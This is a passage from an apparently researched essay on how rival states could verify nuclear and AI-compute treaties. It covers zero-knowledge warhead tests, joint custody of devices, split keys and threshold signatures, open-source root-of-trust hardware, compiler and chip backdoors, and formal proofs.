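If the two items differ only by chance, the result should be about 12, the number of ranges. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their test and left negotiators to choose the real limit, which would have to allow for small differences between genuine warheads. They measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then added a weak caesium-137 source and measured the two together another 150 times. The two sets of results were clearly separate. At the radiation levels expected in an inspection, each measurement would take two to three minutes.

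Their first argument for old hardware is that a processor this slow, with so little memory, leaves hardly any room for hidden software. Their second is that a saboteur in the 1970s, unlike one today, could not have known that a chip would end up in an instrument nobody had yet imagined, so the chip is unlikely to contain a backdoor aimed at it. Forty years of users would probably have found any general-purpose backdoor.

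The second argument applies only to chips that really are old. Factories still make the 6502, and a host could put a new chip in an old package. A 28-nanometre process could fit about 80,000 features in the area of one 8-micrometre feature, the size used in the original, so a counterfeit could contain a whole modern processor. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-raying the chips or confirming their age. An examiner would have a good chance of spotting an addition to circuits this large and well documented. Glaser's remark to Princeton that a backdoor would be basically impossible is therefore nearly right for a genuine 6502, but too confident for a chip of unknown origin.

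The processor is also only one part of the instrument. The researchers added two new circuit cards, which include a commercial power supply and a chip that turns the detector's pulses into numbers. If that chip produced false numbers, an untampered 6502 would still process them as if they were correct. The template is also a problem, because it contains the secrets that the barrier should protect and somebody has to store it between inspections. So far, the instrument has measured only laboratory sources.

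### Comparing warheads without electronics

Another group at Princeton wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. In the INMM proceedings, Philippe, Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. Suppose each cup holds 37. Alice prepares two buckets with 63 marbles each, and Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket. He finds 100 marbles in each bucket, as he would for any other secret number.

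If Alice cheats with cups of 37 and 30, she can prepare buckets of 63 and 70 so that each pair totals 100. But Bob has a one in two chance of pairing them the other way and finding 107 and 93. Over five rounds, he has a 97 percent chance of catching her. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, because Bob learns nothing except that the claim is true.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues did the same with neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, which fast neutrons can turn into visible bubbles. The host secretly exposes each detector beforehand to create the complement of the picture that a genuine warhead would produce. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item. If the item is a genuine warhead, passing a neutron beam through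 it brings every detector to the same agreed total number of bubbles, and the inspector sees a blank picture.

Random variation could have leaked information, since a count of 300 bubbles varies less than a count of 1,200. But the sum of two independent radiation counts varies exactly as much as a single count of the same size, so the noise in the final picture is the same whatever the warhead looks like.

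The researchers used patterns of aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. The agreed total was about 1,200 bubbles. The matching pattern gave a blank picture. They easily detected a mirror-image pattern, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine item would produce a result that unusual about 1.3 percent of the time, so an inspector would want more measurements before accusing anyone.

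The chance of getting away with a fake follows the same logic as the marbles. Suppose there are *n* items including the genuine reference, the host has faked all the others, and it has prepared detectors to suit the fakes. The one honest set of detectors has a 1/*n* chance of ending up with the reference. Otherwise something is mismatched, and the inspector overlooks the mismatch with a probability of at most *β*. The host's chance of escaping is at most

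1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*β*.

With ten items and *β* = 0.1, this is 19 percent. A second independent round reduces it to 3.6 percent and a third to 0.7 percent.

The detectors have no electronics, so there is no chip to hide a trojan in. The inspector can examine them afterwards because they no longer contain a secret, but only if the host has prepared them correctly. If the host mixes up two sets by mistake, the picture will show part of the warhead's design.

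Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia, objects in *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* (2017) that a host would have to keep the prepared detectors away from the inspector, who would then find it hard to trust the result. The random choice addresses part of this objection because it works even if the host prepared everything, but it doesn't help if the host can tamper with the detectors after the choice.

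Marleau's own method places two objects on opposite sides of a detector inside a rotating cylinder. One half of the cylinder has the reverse of the other half's hole pattern, so identical objects cancel out and the detector counts at a steady rate. The inspector can watch the data live. The method worked with two identical pieces of plutonium oxide, but slight misalignment can reveal the objects' outlines. Other groups encrypt the secret physically. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, for example, describes placing a filter of unknown thickness in the neutron beam along with the warhead.

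All of these comparisons need one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine. An inspector could pick one at random from a deployed missile, on the assumption that a state would not arm its missiles with fakes. Somebody then has to guard this reference warhead.

### What random settings can reveal

Vavrek and colleagues' differential fuzz testing allows modern electronics and looks for signs of tampering by comparing an instrument's responses to the same random settings before and after the host has had it. In their first trial, the malicious software was active only between two and three o'clock, when the host expected the inspection. The researchers made 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, with the instrument's clock set at random between one and four. No comparison crossed the alarm level on a clean instrument, but 38 did on the altered one, close to the third expected from the timing.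 A second malicious program, which detected and corrected unusual total counts, set off the alarm in 70 of 100 comparisons.

In the second trial the researchers had to raise the alarm level from 2 to 4, probably because the detector's sensitivity had drifted between runs. Even at that level, the clean instrument appears to have given one false alarm, at the start. A treaty would need a detector that is less sensitive to temperature, or a host could attribute every alarm to temperature changes.

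The high detection rates depended on triggers that were easy to set off. A hundred tests would almost certainly set off a trigger that responded to a third of the random settings, but would have a 37 percent chance of missing one that responded to one setting in a hundred. A trigger that responded only to weapon-grade plutonium would have gone undetected, because the researchers tested with caesium. They suggest testing with plutonium or uranium, which would make the tests more cumbersome.

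Vavrek and colleagues also doubt that the method would help much with information barriers. A barrier shows one to six yes-or-no answers, which leaves little to compare, and its designers deliberately give it few settings to vary. The method suits instruments that show their data. Making several copies of an instrument could help, because inspectors could run different tests on each copy and take the unused ones apart.

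### Has anyone proved an electronic instrument clean?

Specialists often claim, with varying strength, that no accepted method can prove an electronic system free of hidden weaknesses. In 2014 Philippe, Glaser and colleagues wrote that no information barrier had achieved both perfect secrecy for the host and perfect reliability for the inspector, and that it might be impossible to convince truly sceptical parties. In 2019 Kütt and Glaser wrote that no viable and widely accepted system had emerged.

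The most specific version, also from 2019, is Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, from Sandia. It divides the building of an instrument into stages and asks the inspector to compare each stage's result with the previous one. If both sides already trust one copy of a program, they can check another copy against it bit by bit. But to trust the first copy, someone must show that it does everything in the specification and nothing more. Brotz writes that the tools for such comparisons were often still research projects or did not exist, and that even a positive result would probably leave some doubt.

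*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) states that complete physical inspection of digital chips with features smaller than a micrometre is still not possible. Its solution is an analog barrier that processes the detector's signals without digital chips. In an experiment, it reliably distinguished highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium.

The microscope method of Puschner and colleagues, however, worked well on chips with features far below a micrometre. Inspectors can now gather strong evidence about a sample of small chips, but because the method destroys the chips it examines, they still cannot get proof about the particular chip inside a working instrument.

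### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studies three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed. That preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. Information barriers give reason for caution about this requirement, because nuclear arms control succeeded mostly by counting missiles and bombers and never had to rely on a barrier.

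The amount of data is the most obvious difference. Kütt and Glaser's instrument handles about 2,000 gamma rays per second, at one byte each. A link between AI servers can carry 100 gigabytes per second, 50 million times as much. No 1970s processor could compute fingerprints at that speed, so a verification device on such a link needs much newer chips and loses most of the protection that old ones offer. Two states could still get a weaker form of that protection by buying ordinary network chips made before anyone proposed the treaty, although a general backdoor is easier to imagine in those than in a 6502.

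A bigger difficulty is that the rules for AI might keep changing. The physics of plutonium stays the same, so a warhead instrument can run the same test with the same program for decades. A limit on AI training might need a new definition every year as methods improve. Both sides would have to examine a device's program again after each change, and each examination would give somebody a new opportunity to tamper.

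The fingerprinting device of Cankaya and colleagues partly avoids this problem. It computes a hash of the traffic, a task as fixed as any in a warhead inspection, and doesn't need the rules to do so. The separate computing facility applies the rules later. But this facility is itself an information barrier, because it takes in secret data and puts out a verdict. It has to rerun AI computations, which requires modern processors and complicated software, so the two sides would have to trust a machine far more complex than the one that failed to impress the Russian inspector.

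An open mode would be useful there too. The inspector could submit computations with known answers, some accurately described and some deliberately misdescribed, and see whether the facility told them apart. The two sides could mix these cases with real ones at random so that the machine couldn't detect which were tests. Digital data make this much easier than it was with plutonium, because nobody has to make or transport a sample, or fill in a groove.

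*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system will do harm. This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans dangerous behaviour, but a weaker one against a limit on computation, because the number of chips, their power use and the traffic between them can be physically measured. States that want to verify an agreement with instruments therefore have a reason to set limits on quantities that instruments can measure, even where those quantities are only a rough guide to the danger.

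## How can two rivals share control of one device?

If nobody can prove that the device in the data centre has not been compromised, the two states can at least make it hard for either to change it alone. Under joint custody, neither side can open, alter or use a device without the other. The states can arrange this with locks and seals, cryptographic keys, or both.

### Locks, seals and cameras

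The simplest arrangement is a steel cabinet with two locks, one controlled by each side. The locks only delay tampering, because a host left alone with the cabinet could cut it open and replace it with a copy. Seals can reveal this because each has a unique pattern that is hard to reproduce. Each side can apply its own kind of seal, so that an intruder has to forge both.

The IAEA's handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes a similar precaution for nuclear material that is hard to reach. The agency often monitors each likely removal route with two devices that can't both be fooled in the same way, such as a seal and a camera. The camera takes pictures often enough to show any moving item at least twice. In 2011 the agency had about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites.

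For a device in a data centre, each side could point its own camera at the cabinet, provided the inspector's camera saw nothing else. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several tamper-resistant enclosures around the electronics, each made by a different bloc. An intruder from one bloc would then have to defeat at least one enclosure designed by another bloc.

### New START's rules for detectors

New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* let inspectors bring their own radiation detectors and also let the host provide them if both sides agreed.

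| | Inspectors supply | Host supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a sample unit to buy or examine | Host | Inspecting country |
| Who may take the stored sets partly apart | Host, with inspectors present | Inspecting country, with the host present |
| Who provides the storage containers | Inspecting country | Host, but the inspecting country seals them |
| Who chooses a set on the day | Inspectors | Inspectors |
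| Who operates it at the missile | Host | Host |

The country that received the sample had 30 days to accept or reject the model. The supplier then placed one to three sets in a secure room at the point where inspectors entered the host's country, and nobody could reach the sets unless both sides were present. The host had up to eight hours to examine the inspectors' sets, down from five days under the earlier START I treaty, according to the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*.

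Inspectors had up to four hours to test the set they chose. They used their own equipment to take two readings of the background radiation, which could differ by at most 30 percent of their average. They then held a neutron source against the detector, and its sensitivity had to be within 15 percent of the value marked on it.

At the missile, the host measured the background again. With an average background of *b* counts, an object passed as non-nuclear if it gave no more than *b* + 4√*b* counts. For a background of 100, the limit was 140. A detector that always missed 15 percent of neutrons could pass the sensitivity test, but this would hardly help a cheat, because the detector would undercount the background too. An object that should read 200 would read 170, and the limit would fall to 122. But none of these tests would expose a detector that counted correctly until it received a secret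 trigger.

The treaty's rules for satellite receivers are a neater case of joint custody. Inspectors used the receivers to confirm that they were at the right silo, and the host supplied two. Each side picked one known location for testing them, and the readings had to be accurate to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres of latitude. Inspectors then sealed the receivers in a container, which the host carried to the silo and opened in front of them. If the seal was broken, the inspectors recorded it and the inspection continued. Inspectors supplied their own detectors, and could use a spare set if all the stored containers showed signs of tampering.

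### Choosing among identical copies

When inspectors supplied the detectors, they also chose which set to use. This protected them from a host that had tampered with only one set. But it gave the host little protection, because a dishonest inspecting country could have submitted a clean sample and stored a rigged set.

A host would be better protected if it made the choice itself. Suppose the inspector's country delivers *N* identical devices. The host picks one at random for use and takes *k* of the others home to dismantle. If *m* devices are rigged and dismantling always reveals it, the chance that a rigged device goes into use without the host finding another is

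(*m*/*N*) × C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N* − 1, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With ten devices and three dismantled, rigging one gives the cheat a 10 percent chance of success. Rigging two gives 13 percent, the best available, but also a 53 percent chance of exposure. Rigging four gives less than 10 percent.

Even if the states dismantle all nine unused devices, a cheat who rigged just one of the ten has a 10 percent chance that it is the one in use. With *N* copies, the chance cannot fall below 1/*N*, so the states need many copies as well as many examinations. With 100 copies and 99 dismantled, it is 1 percent. The unused copies have never held any secrets, so neither side needs to object to their removal.

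The method carries a risk for the supplier, because a host that takes copies home can also practise tampering with them. The two sides should therefore seal the chosen device as soon as the host picks it.

### Equipment that the IAEA shares

The IAEA shares some equipment with the plants it inspects, mainly to save money and reduce its staff's exposure to radiation. In one plant, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors that tracks plutonium powder, and inspectors use its readings too.

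*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) explains the conditions under which the IAEA and an operator can share equipment. The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the operator can't open it without the agency present, even when it breaks down. The agency must approve and install every software patch. It also tries to withhold the readings until the operator has declared how much material it has, because an operator who knew the readings could adjust its declaration to exploit measurement error. A data centre's host should likewise describe its computations before it learns which records the inspector will test.

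The agency's partners often ask why it doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that trusting a partner would let it alter the equipment or the data, so the agency has to treat the partner as a potential adversary. The agency assumes the adversary has a national government's resources, can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on, and knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys.

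These rules protect the inspector much better than the host. A plant operator may accept them because the IAEA is an international agency with a legal right to inspect. China would be unlikely to let an American inspector alone install software on a device that carried all of a data centre's traffic, and the United States would have the same objection to a Chinese inspector.

### Splitting a key

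Cryptographic keys can extend joint custody to software and data. Suppose a device encrypts its stored records with the key 7291, and neither state should be able to open them alone. One state gets a random number, 4856. The other gets 3445, chosen so that adding the two numbers digit by digit, without carrying, gives the key:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Other half | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
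| Key | 7 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

In the second column, 8 + 4 is 12, and only the 2 is kept. A state that holds 4856 has learned nothing about the key. Every possible key matches exactly one possible other half (for 0000, it would be 6254), so all 10,000 keys remain equally likely. Giving each state two of the key's digits would be much worse, since a state that knew the first two digits, 72, would have only 100 keys left to try.

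The key is vulnerable when a machine creates it and when a machine puts its halves back together, because either machine could keep a copy. The states can avoid this by computing with the halves separately, so that no machine ever holds the whole key, but each state still has to trust the equipment that handles its own half.

### Separate signatures and thresholds

Requiring a separate signature from each state avoids the need for a shared secret. Each state keeps its own complete private key, and the device stores both public keys. It installs new firmware only if both states have signed it. The signatures also leave a record of what each state approved. But they can't hide data, so a split key is still better for keeping records secret.

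A threshold scheme lets any *k* of *n* parties act together. For example, a machine can share the number 7 among three parties, so that any two can recover it, by drawing a straight line with height 7 at position 0 and a random slope, say 4. The machine keeps only the remainder of each height after division by 11, which gives 0, 4 and 8 at positions 1, 2 and 3. Each party gets one of these points. Two points determine the line and therefore the 7, while one point leaves all eleven possible numbers equally likely. Thresholds also work with separate signatures, because the device can count the valid ones.

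| Decision | Suitable control | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Install new firmware | Signatures from both states | One state blocks an urgent repair |
| Change rules among many states | Signatures from a set number of states | A majority acts against one member |
| Open stored secret records | Split key | One state refuses or loses its half |

The device's ordinary reports should not need both states' permission, because a host that had broken the agreement would refuse to release the evidence. The states could encrypt the secret records with a key split between them and have the device automatically show both sides the fingerprints and the final yes-or-no verdict.

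### Approval by a quorum of states

Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states control the rules that the processors described earlier check. The processors could require several states to approve a large training run.

In the basic version of Aarne and Petrie's proposed voting scheme, a few major states or blocs are approvers, and the factory puts their public keys into each processor. New firmware needs every approver's signature and expires after a set period. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller number of them, perhaps a majority, can extend the old one.

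Aarne and Petrie also consider weighted voting, in which an update needs *k* of *n* votes. A state can block an update by itself only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. If an update needs seven votes out of ten, a state with three can be outvoted, but a state with four can't. (Aarne and Petrie put the number needed at *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) They expect each major state to insist on a veto, because otherwise the others could pass a rule that slowed down only its chips.

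Extensions allow a different kind of cheating. A state could publicly sign stricter firmware, secretly sign an extension of the old version, and keep using the old version in some of its data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for a few states to block extensions that the others need. With only two approvers, no compromise is possible. Either one signature is enough, and each state can secretly extend its own firmware, or both are required, and each can let the other's chips expire by refusing to sign.

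### Flipping a coin with a rival

Two rivals sometimes need a random number that neither can choose, for example to decide which copy of a device to use. Cankaya and colleagues need such numbers for their fingerprinting device, which replaces freely chosen fields in network traffic so that nobody can hide messages in them. The host and the inspector each bring their own number generator and follow three steps:

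1. **Commit.** Each generator picks a secret number and sends the other side a hash commitment to it.
2. **Reveal.** After both commitments have arrived, each side discloses its number, and the other checks it against the commitment.
3. **Combine.** Both sides compare the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ.

If the host picks 0110 and the inspector picks 1011, the result is 1101, which is 13 in decimal. The two sides could use this number to select device 13 from a set numbered 0 to 15. The result is unpredictable as long as one side picked its number at random, even if the other side's generator is rigged.

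A hash of a four-bit number alone would be useless as a commitment, because the other side could hash all 16 possibilities and see which one matched. Each side therefore has to add a long random string to its number before hashing and disclose the string later. A side that sees the other's number first can also work out the result and, if it dislikes it, refuse to reveal its own number. The agreement should treat a refusal as a violation, or at least not let the refusing side start again.

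Cankaya and colleagues' device prepares the numbers in bulk and uses them in a fixed order, so traffic doesn't have to wait for each coin flip. Both sides watch the output to check that the device has used the agreed numbers. They need this check because the device could otherwise ignore the coin flips without being detected.

### How a rigged chip gets around two keys

Suppose an American and a Chinese official each keep a signing key in a safe, and the device should install firmware only with both signatures. An honest chip checks the American signature, then the Chinese one, and rejects the firmware if either is missing. Now suppose that one state's agents altered the chip at the factory:

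1. The attacker writes firmware that leaves certain traffic out of the fingerprints, and puts a secret 64-bit number at the beginning of the file.
2. The attacker sends the file to the device with two worthless signatures.
3. The hidden circuit recognises the number and reports both signatures as valid.
4. The chip installs the firmware, which then reports the hash of the approved version as its own.

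Both keys are still in their safes, and every seal is intact. Requiring five signatures instead of two would not help, because the same circuit could approve all five. Testers trying random files would almost certainly miss the trigger, as the earlier calculation for a 64-bit number showed.

A split key has the same weakness if a rigged chip combines the halves, because the chip can leak the complete key through a subliminal channel. Joint control over keys stops one state from misusing a device that works as intended, but it doesn't protect against a rigged chip. The states would still need some check on the chip itself, such as a second chip whose output must match.

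### Deadlock, lost keys and withdrawal

A veto protects each state from hostile changes, but it also lets each state block repairs. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly dangerous case, in which a state finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's chips, so that only its own keep working when the firmware expires.

They suggest that expired chips could fall back on basic rules that still allow small computations, though they expect this to be very difficult to build at first. Another option is to make updates voluntary and let them only loosen the rules. No state could then use an update to impose new restrictions, but nobody could force anyone to install a security fix either.

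Deadlock is less dangerous for a device that only computes fingerprints. Its task rarely changes, so its firmware doesn't need to expire. If the states can't agree on a repair, the old version can keep running while the inspector decides how much to trust it.

A lost key can be as damaging as a veto. If one state loses its half of a split key, nobody can open the records. If it loses a signing key, the device can never accept another update, unless the designers included a way to replace keys, which an attacker might also use. Giving a neutral country a third share in a two-out-of-three scheme protects against the loss of one share, but that country and one rival could act together against the other. The states could limit this risk by letting the neutral country help recover old records but not approve new firmware.

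No system of keys can make a state stay in an agreement. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024), the United States declared Russia in breach of the treaty in January 2023 for refusing to allow inspections. Vladimir Putin announced a month later that Russia was suspending its participation. Inspectors can't check seals without visiting them, but they would notice at once if a device that reports continuously went silent. The departing host would still have the device, however, and could take it apart at leisure. Each device should therefore have its own keys, so that breaking into one doesn't compromise the others.

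Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when leaving would pay. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, winning an AI race a value of *U*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. If an uncontrolled race has a probability *d* of ending in catastrophe, and the first state to leave would otherwise win with probability *w*, leaving pays only if

*U*(1 − *d*)*w* > 1.

With *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the first state to leave would need more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If states valued winning twice as much as cooperation, 56 percent would be enough. These inputs are guesses, but the model shows why the speed of the other side's response matters. If the devices only report, a state that detects a withdrawal can use its own chips freely the same day. If the devices also enforce rules, that state may first have to find a way to unlock its chips.

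Requiring unanimous approval causes a further problem when a state leaves the agreement. Its public key would still be in every processor, so the remaining states could not update their own chips without its signature. The designers could let the remaining states remove a departed member's key, but the same function would let them expel a current member for using its veto.

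## Would publishing the design settle the matter?

Shared keys can't protect two states from a chip that its designers rigged. But if the designers publish their work, each state's own engineers can check it for a backdoor before a factory makes the chip. Several projects now publish security hardware designs under licences that let anyone use, change and manufacture them.

### OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4

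OpenTitan is a complete root-of-trust chip. Google developed it with several partners, and lowRISC, a British non-profit, maintains it. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first version, which was shipping in Chromebooks by March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Google expected to install it in its own data centres later that year. Anyone can read the chip's digital logic and see the results of the 40,000 or more tests run on it every night, according to OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

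Other parts of the chip stay closed. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* lists analogue circuits, the foundry's memory and power blocks, and some of the vendor's software as usually proprietary. According to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*, the analogue block provides the clocks, power, tamper sensors and raw random bits, and Nuvoton controls most of its defences. The write-once memory that holds the root keys is also proprietary.

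A saboteur would most want to tamper with these parts. Becker and colleagues used a trojan to show that rigged random numbers can pass the standard tests. The two states could reduce this danger with a version of the earlier coin flip. When the device creates its key, each state would feed in a secret random number, and the published logic would mix both numbers with the chip's own.

Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into larger data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded it in 2022, and the CHIPS Alliance, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, hosts it. Mains (2026) reports in *CHIPS Alliance 2025* that adoption is widespread in cloud, memory and storage chips. The project publishes the block's logic, firmware and test results, but chipmakers can keep the rest of their chips secret.

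An open root of trust can still be large. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) lists 1,640,145 logic gates for the whole Caliptra subsystem, about 62 percent of them for cryptography and key handling. That is nearly as many as in the processor to which King and colleagues added a hidden mode using 1,341 extra gates.

Anyone can contribute to Caliptra, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) states that the four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. Three American companies can therefore overrule everyone else on these issues. A Chinese group could legally make its own version, but American engineers would then have to examine it from the start.

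seL4 is software, a small operating-system kernel that controls what every other program on a computer may do. Researchers in Australia wrote it, and the non-profit seL4 Foundation now oversees it. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The Chinese carmaker NIO has since used seL4 in its vehicles' operating system, so engineers in China already know it well.

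Aarne and Petrie name all three projects as possible foundations for treaty hardware. They note that such projects typically have few resources, and that governments or philanthropists could easily provide more.

### Between the source and the chip

Engineers describe a chip's logic in a language that resembles computer code, and open projects publish that description. Turning it into a working chip takes several more steps, and someone could change the design at any of them.

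| Step | What could go wrong | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Design software turns the code into gates | The software adds or removes gates | Compare the gates with the code, using another company's software |
| Engineers lay out the cells and wires | Someone swaps a cell | Compare the layout with the list of gates |
| A plant makes the masks that carry the pattern | Someone alters a mask | Inspect the masks |
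| The foundry prints the chip | Someone changes the dopants or uses other masks | Take samples apart |
| A packaging plant encloses the silicon | Someone substitutes another piece | Watch the work and open samples |
| The maker loads keys and firmware | Someone keeps a copy of a key or loads other firmware | Watch the loading and compare hashes |

The layout depends on the foundry's cell library and manufacturing rules, which are usually confidential. In 2020, however, Google and the American foundry SkyWater published the design data for a 130-nanometre process, so designers who use it can publish their complete layouts. Chips made with such an old process are also easier to check under a microscope. No foundry has published the same data for the processes used to make leading AI chips.

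It also matters who signs the firmware. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenTitan's permanent start-up code accepts the first replaceable piece of firmware only if the chip's maker has signed it, and that this piece then checks the owner's firmware. Google says a new owner can take over the chip and control its own updates. Two states could own a chip jointly, but the first piece of firmware would still need the maker's signature unless they arranged to replace the maker's key.

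The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has tested finished OpenTitan chips with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and measurements of their emissions. It used a public catalogue of tests, which other laboratories can repeat (*Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*). Such tests measure how well a chip resists attack, not whether all its transistors match the published source. lowRISC says the chips are not for sale on the open market, which would make it hard for a suspicious state to buy samples anonymously, but it could buy Chromebooks in shops and take the chips out.

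### Thompson's compiler

Even with software, reading the source code isn't enough. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers usually use an existing compiler to translate the source code of the next one into machine code, and an attacker can exploit this:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler translates the login program, it inserts a secret password.
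2. The attacker adds a second rule. When the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both rules.
3. The attacker translates this source, installs the resulting compiler and deletes the two rules from the source.
4. Anyone who uses the installed compiler to translate the clean source gets another compiler with both rules.

Nobody can find the secret password by reading the source of either program.

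One defence is a reproducible build, in which several people translate the same source with the same tools and check that their files match bit for bit. This exposes a single corrupted computer, but if they all use Thompson's compiler, their rigged files will match.

David A. Wheeler answered this in 2005 with diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler should behave like the suspect one, although its machine code will differ. The tester then uses it to compile the same source again and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the two files are identical, the suspect compiler matches its source, unless the unrelated compiler contains a corresponding attack. Rivalry between states makes that exception less likely, because an American and a Chinese compiler are unlikely to share a backdoor.

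These methods establish that a program matches its source, but somebody still has to find any backdoor in the source. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered one in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux computers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust and had hidden the malicious code partly in test files. Freund noticed it because logins were taking about half a second too long. He could then investigate quickly because the files were open, but their openness had not led anyone to suspect a backdoor earlier.

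Chip designers can copy part of this defence. If their design software is deterministic, they can rerun it with the same settings and compare the output files. Two unrelated programs will produce different layouts, so comparing the layouts bit for bit is useless, but engineers can prove mathematically that both compute the same functions.

Comparing files works only up to the factory, because nobody can compute a hash of a physical chip. Wheeler's second step has no counterpart in hardware either, because a chip doesn't manufacture another chip.

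The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has therefore argued for using FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture. Each state could configure one with the published design and vary the placement of the circuits, so the factory could not know where the signing key would be. OpenTitan already runs on FPGAs for development. However, FPGAs are slower and larger than custom chips, and American companies dominate the market. They can also contain undocumented functions, as the Microsemi chip described earlier did.

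### Britain reads Huawei's code

Britain has the longest public record of a state inspecting a distrusted vendor's source code. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre and paid its few dozen staff, but they held British security clearances. From 2014 a senior British security official chaired an oversight board that published annual reports, and outside auditors checked the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

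In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had contained the risks from Huawei's equipment. Its 2019 report described software for a mobile base station that had included 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Some of these versions were long out of date. A later release cut the number of full copies to six, but the inspectors kept finding serious flaws in other products.

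The staff also struggled to establish whether Huawei had built the software in British networks from the source code they read. To find out, they had to build the software themselves and compare it with what Huawei delivered. The 2019 report blamed Huawei's build process, which had poor version control and used obsolete tools, some of which could produce different files from the same source code.

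British officials blamed the defects on bad engineering and reported no backdoor. This is useful evidence, but reviewers can't rule out a change made between the source and the product unless they can match the two.

In May 2020 the United States created another problem for the arrangement by restricting Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident of assessing future Huawei equipment built with replacement parts, and in July the government ordered operators to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

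China has had similar access to American code. Microsoft agreed in 2003 to let Chinese officials inspect Windows source code, but China barred Windows 8 from new government computers in 2014.

A verification device would be easier to review than a telephone network, because it could run a small program designed from the start so that both states could build identical copies. They would have to make this a condition of accepting the device. Britain's inspectors, by contrast, were trying to get identical builds from products that Huawei had already designed.

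### What does a proof about a chip cover?

A formal proof can find flaws that testing misses. Suppose engineers want to prove that a device only ever signs the fingerprint of the traffic it has just received. The proof software covers every possible input at once, including all 2^64 values of a 64-bit trigger. If the published logic contains a trojan that breaks this rule, the proof will fail, and the software may show which value activates the trojan.

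A proof covers only the properties in its specification, so proving that a device signs correctly doesn't show that it keeps its key secret. Caliptra's developers have outside companies prove selected properties of its logic, which is valuable but doesn't prove that the block does nothing else.

Proofs about a chip's logic also don't cover its physical behavior, so they would miss a leak through power consumption, any change made at the foundry, or Yang and colleagues' charge-based trigger. Aarne and Petrie consider the logic well suited to checking after the fact. They expect the physical enclosure to be more difficult, because enclosure design is a less mature science than cryptography.

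seL4 gives an idea of the cost and the limits. The proof specific to the kernel took about 11 person-years and exposed more than 140 defects in the C code. It assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of low-level code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues extended the proof to the kernel's machine code on one type of processor, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The processor was still an assumption. If its maker had given it a hidden mode, an attacker could take control beneath a kernel that was provably correct.

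Two rival states can both use a machine-checked proof without trusting whoever wrote it, because each can write its own small program to check every step. They would still have to agree on what the specification should require.

This makes AI useful for the work, because a wrong suggestion from a language model will fail the check. Hasan and colleagues survey systems in which such models draft the properties for proof software to test, and insist that engineers back the models' output with simulations or formal reasoning. But a model can draft a property that is true but irrelevant, and the proof software will accept it, so people still have to read what the software has proved.

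### What AI reviewers found in 2026

AI systems can also search open designs for flaws. MacDonald and colleagues built AI agents that read a project's code, challenge each other's findings and write tests to reproduce the flaws. They ran the agents on Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for servers. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. Of these, 37 came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware, and some of those 37 are duplicates.

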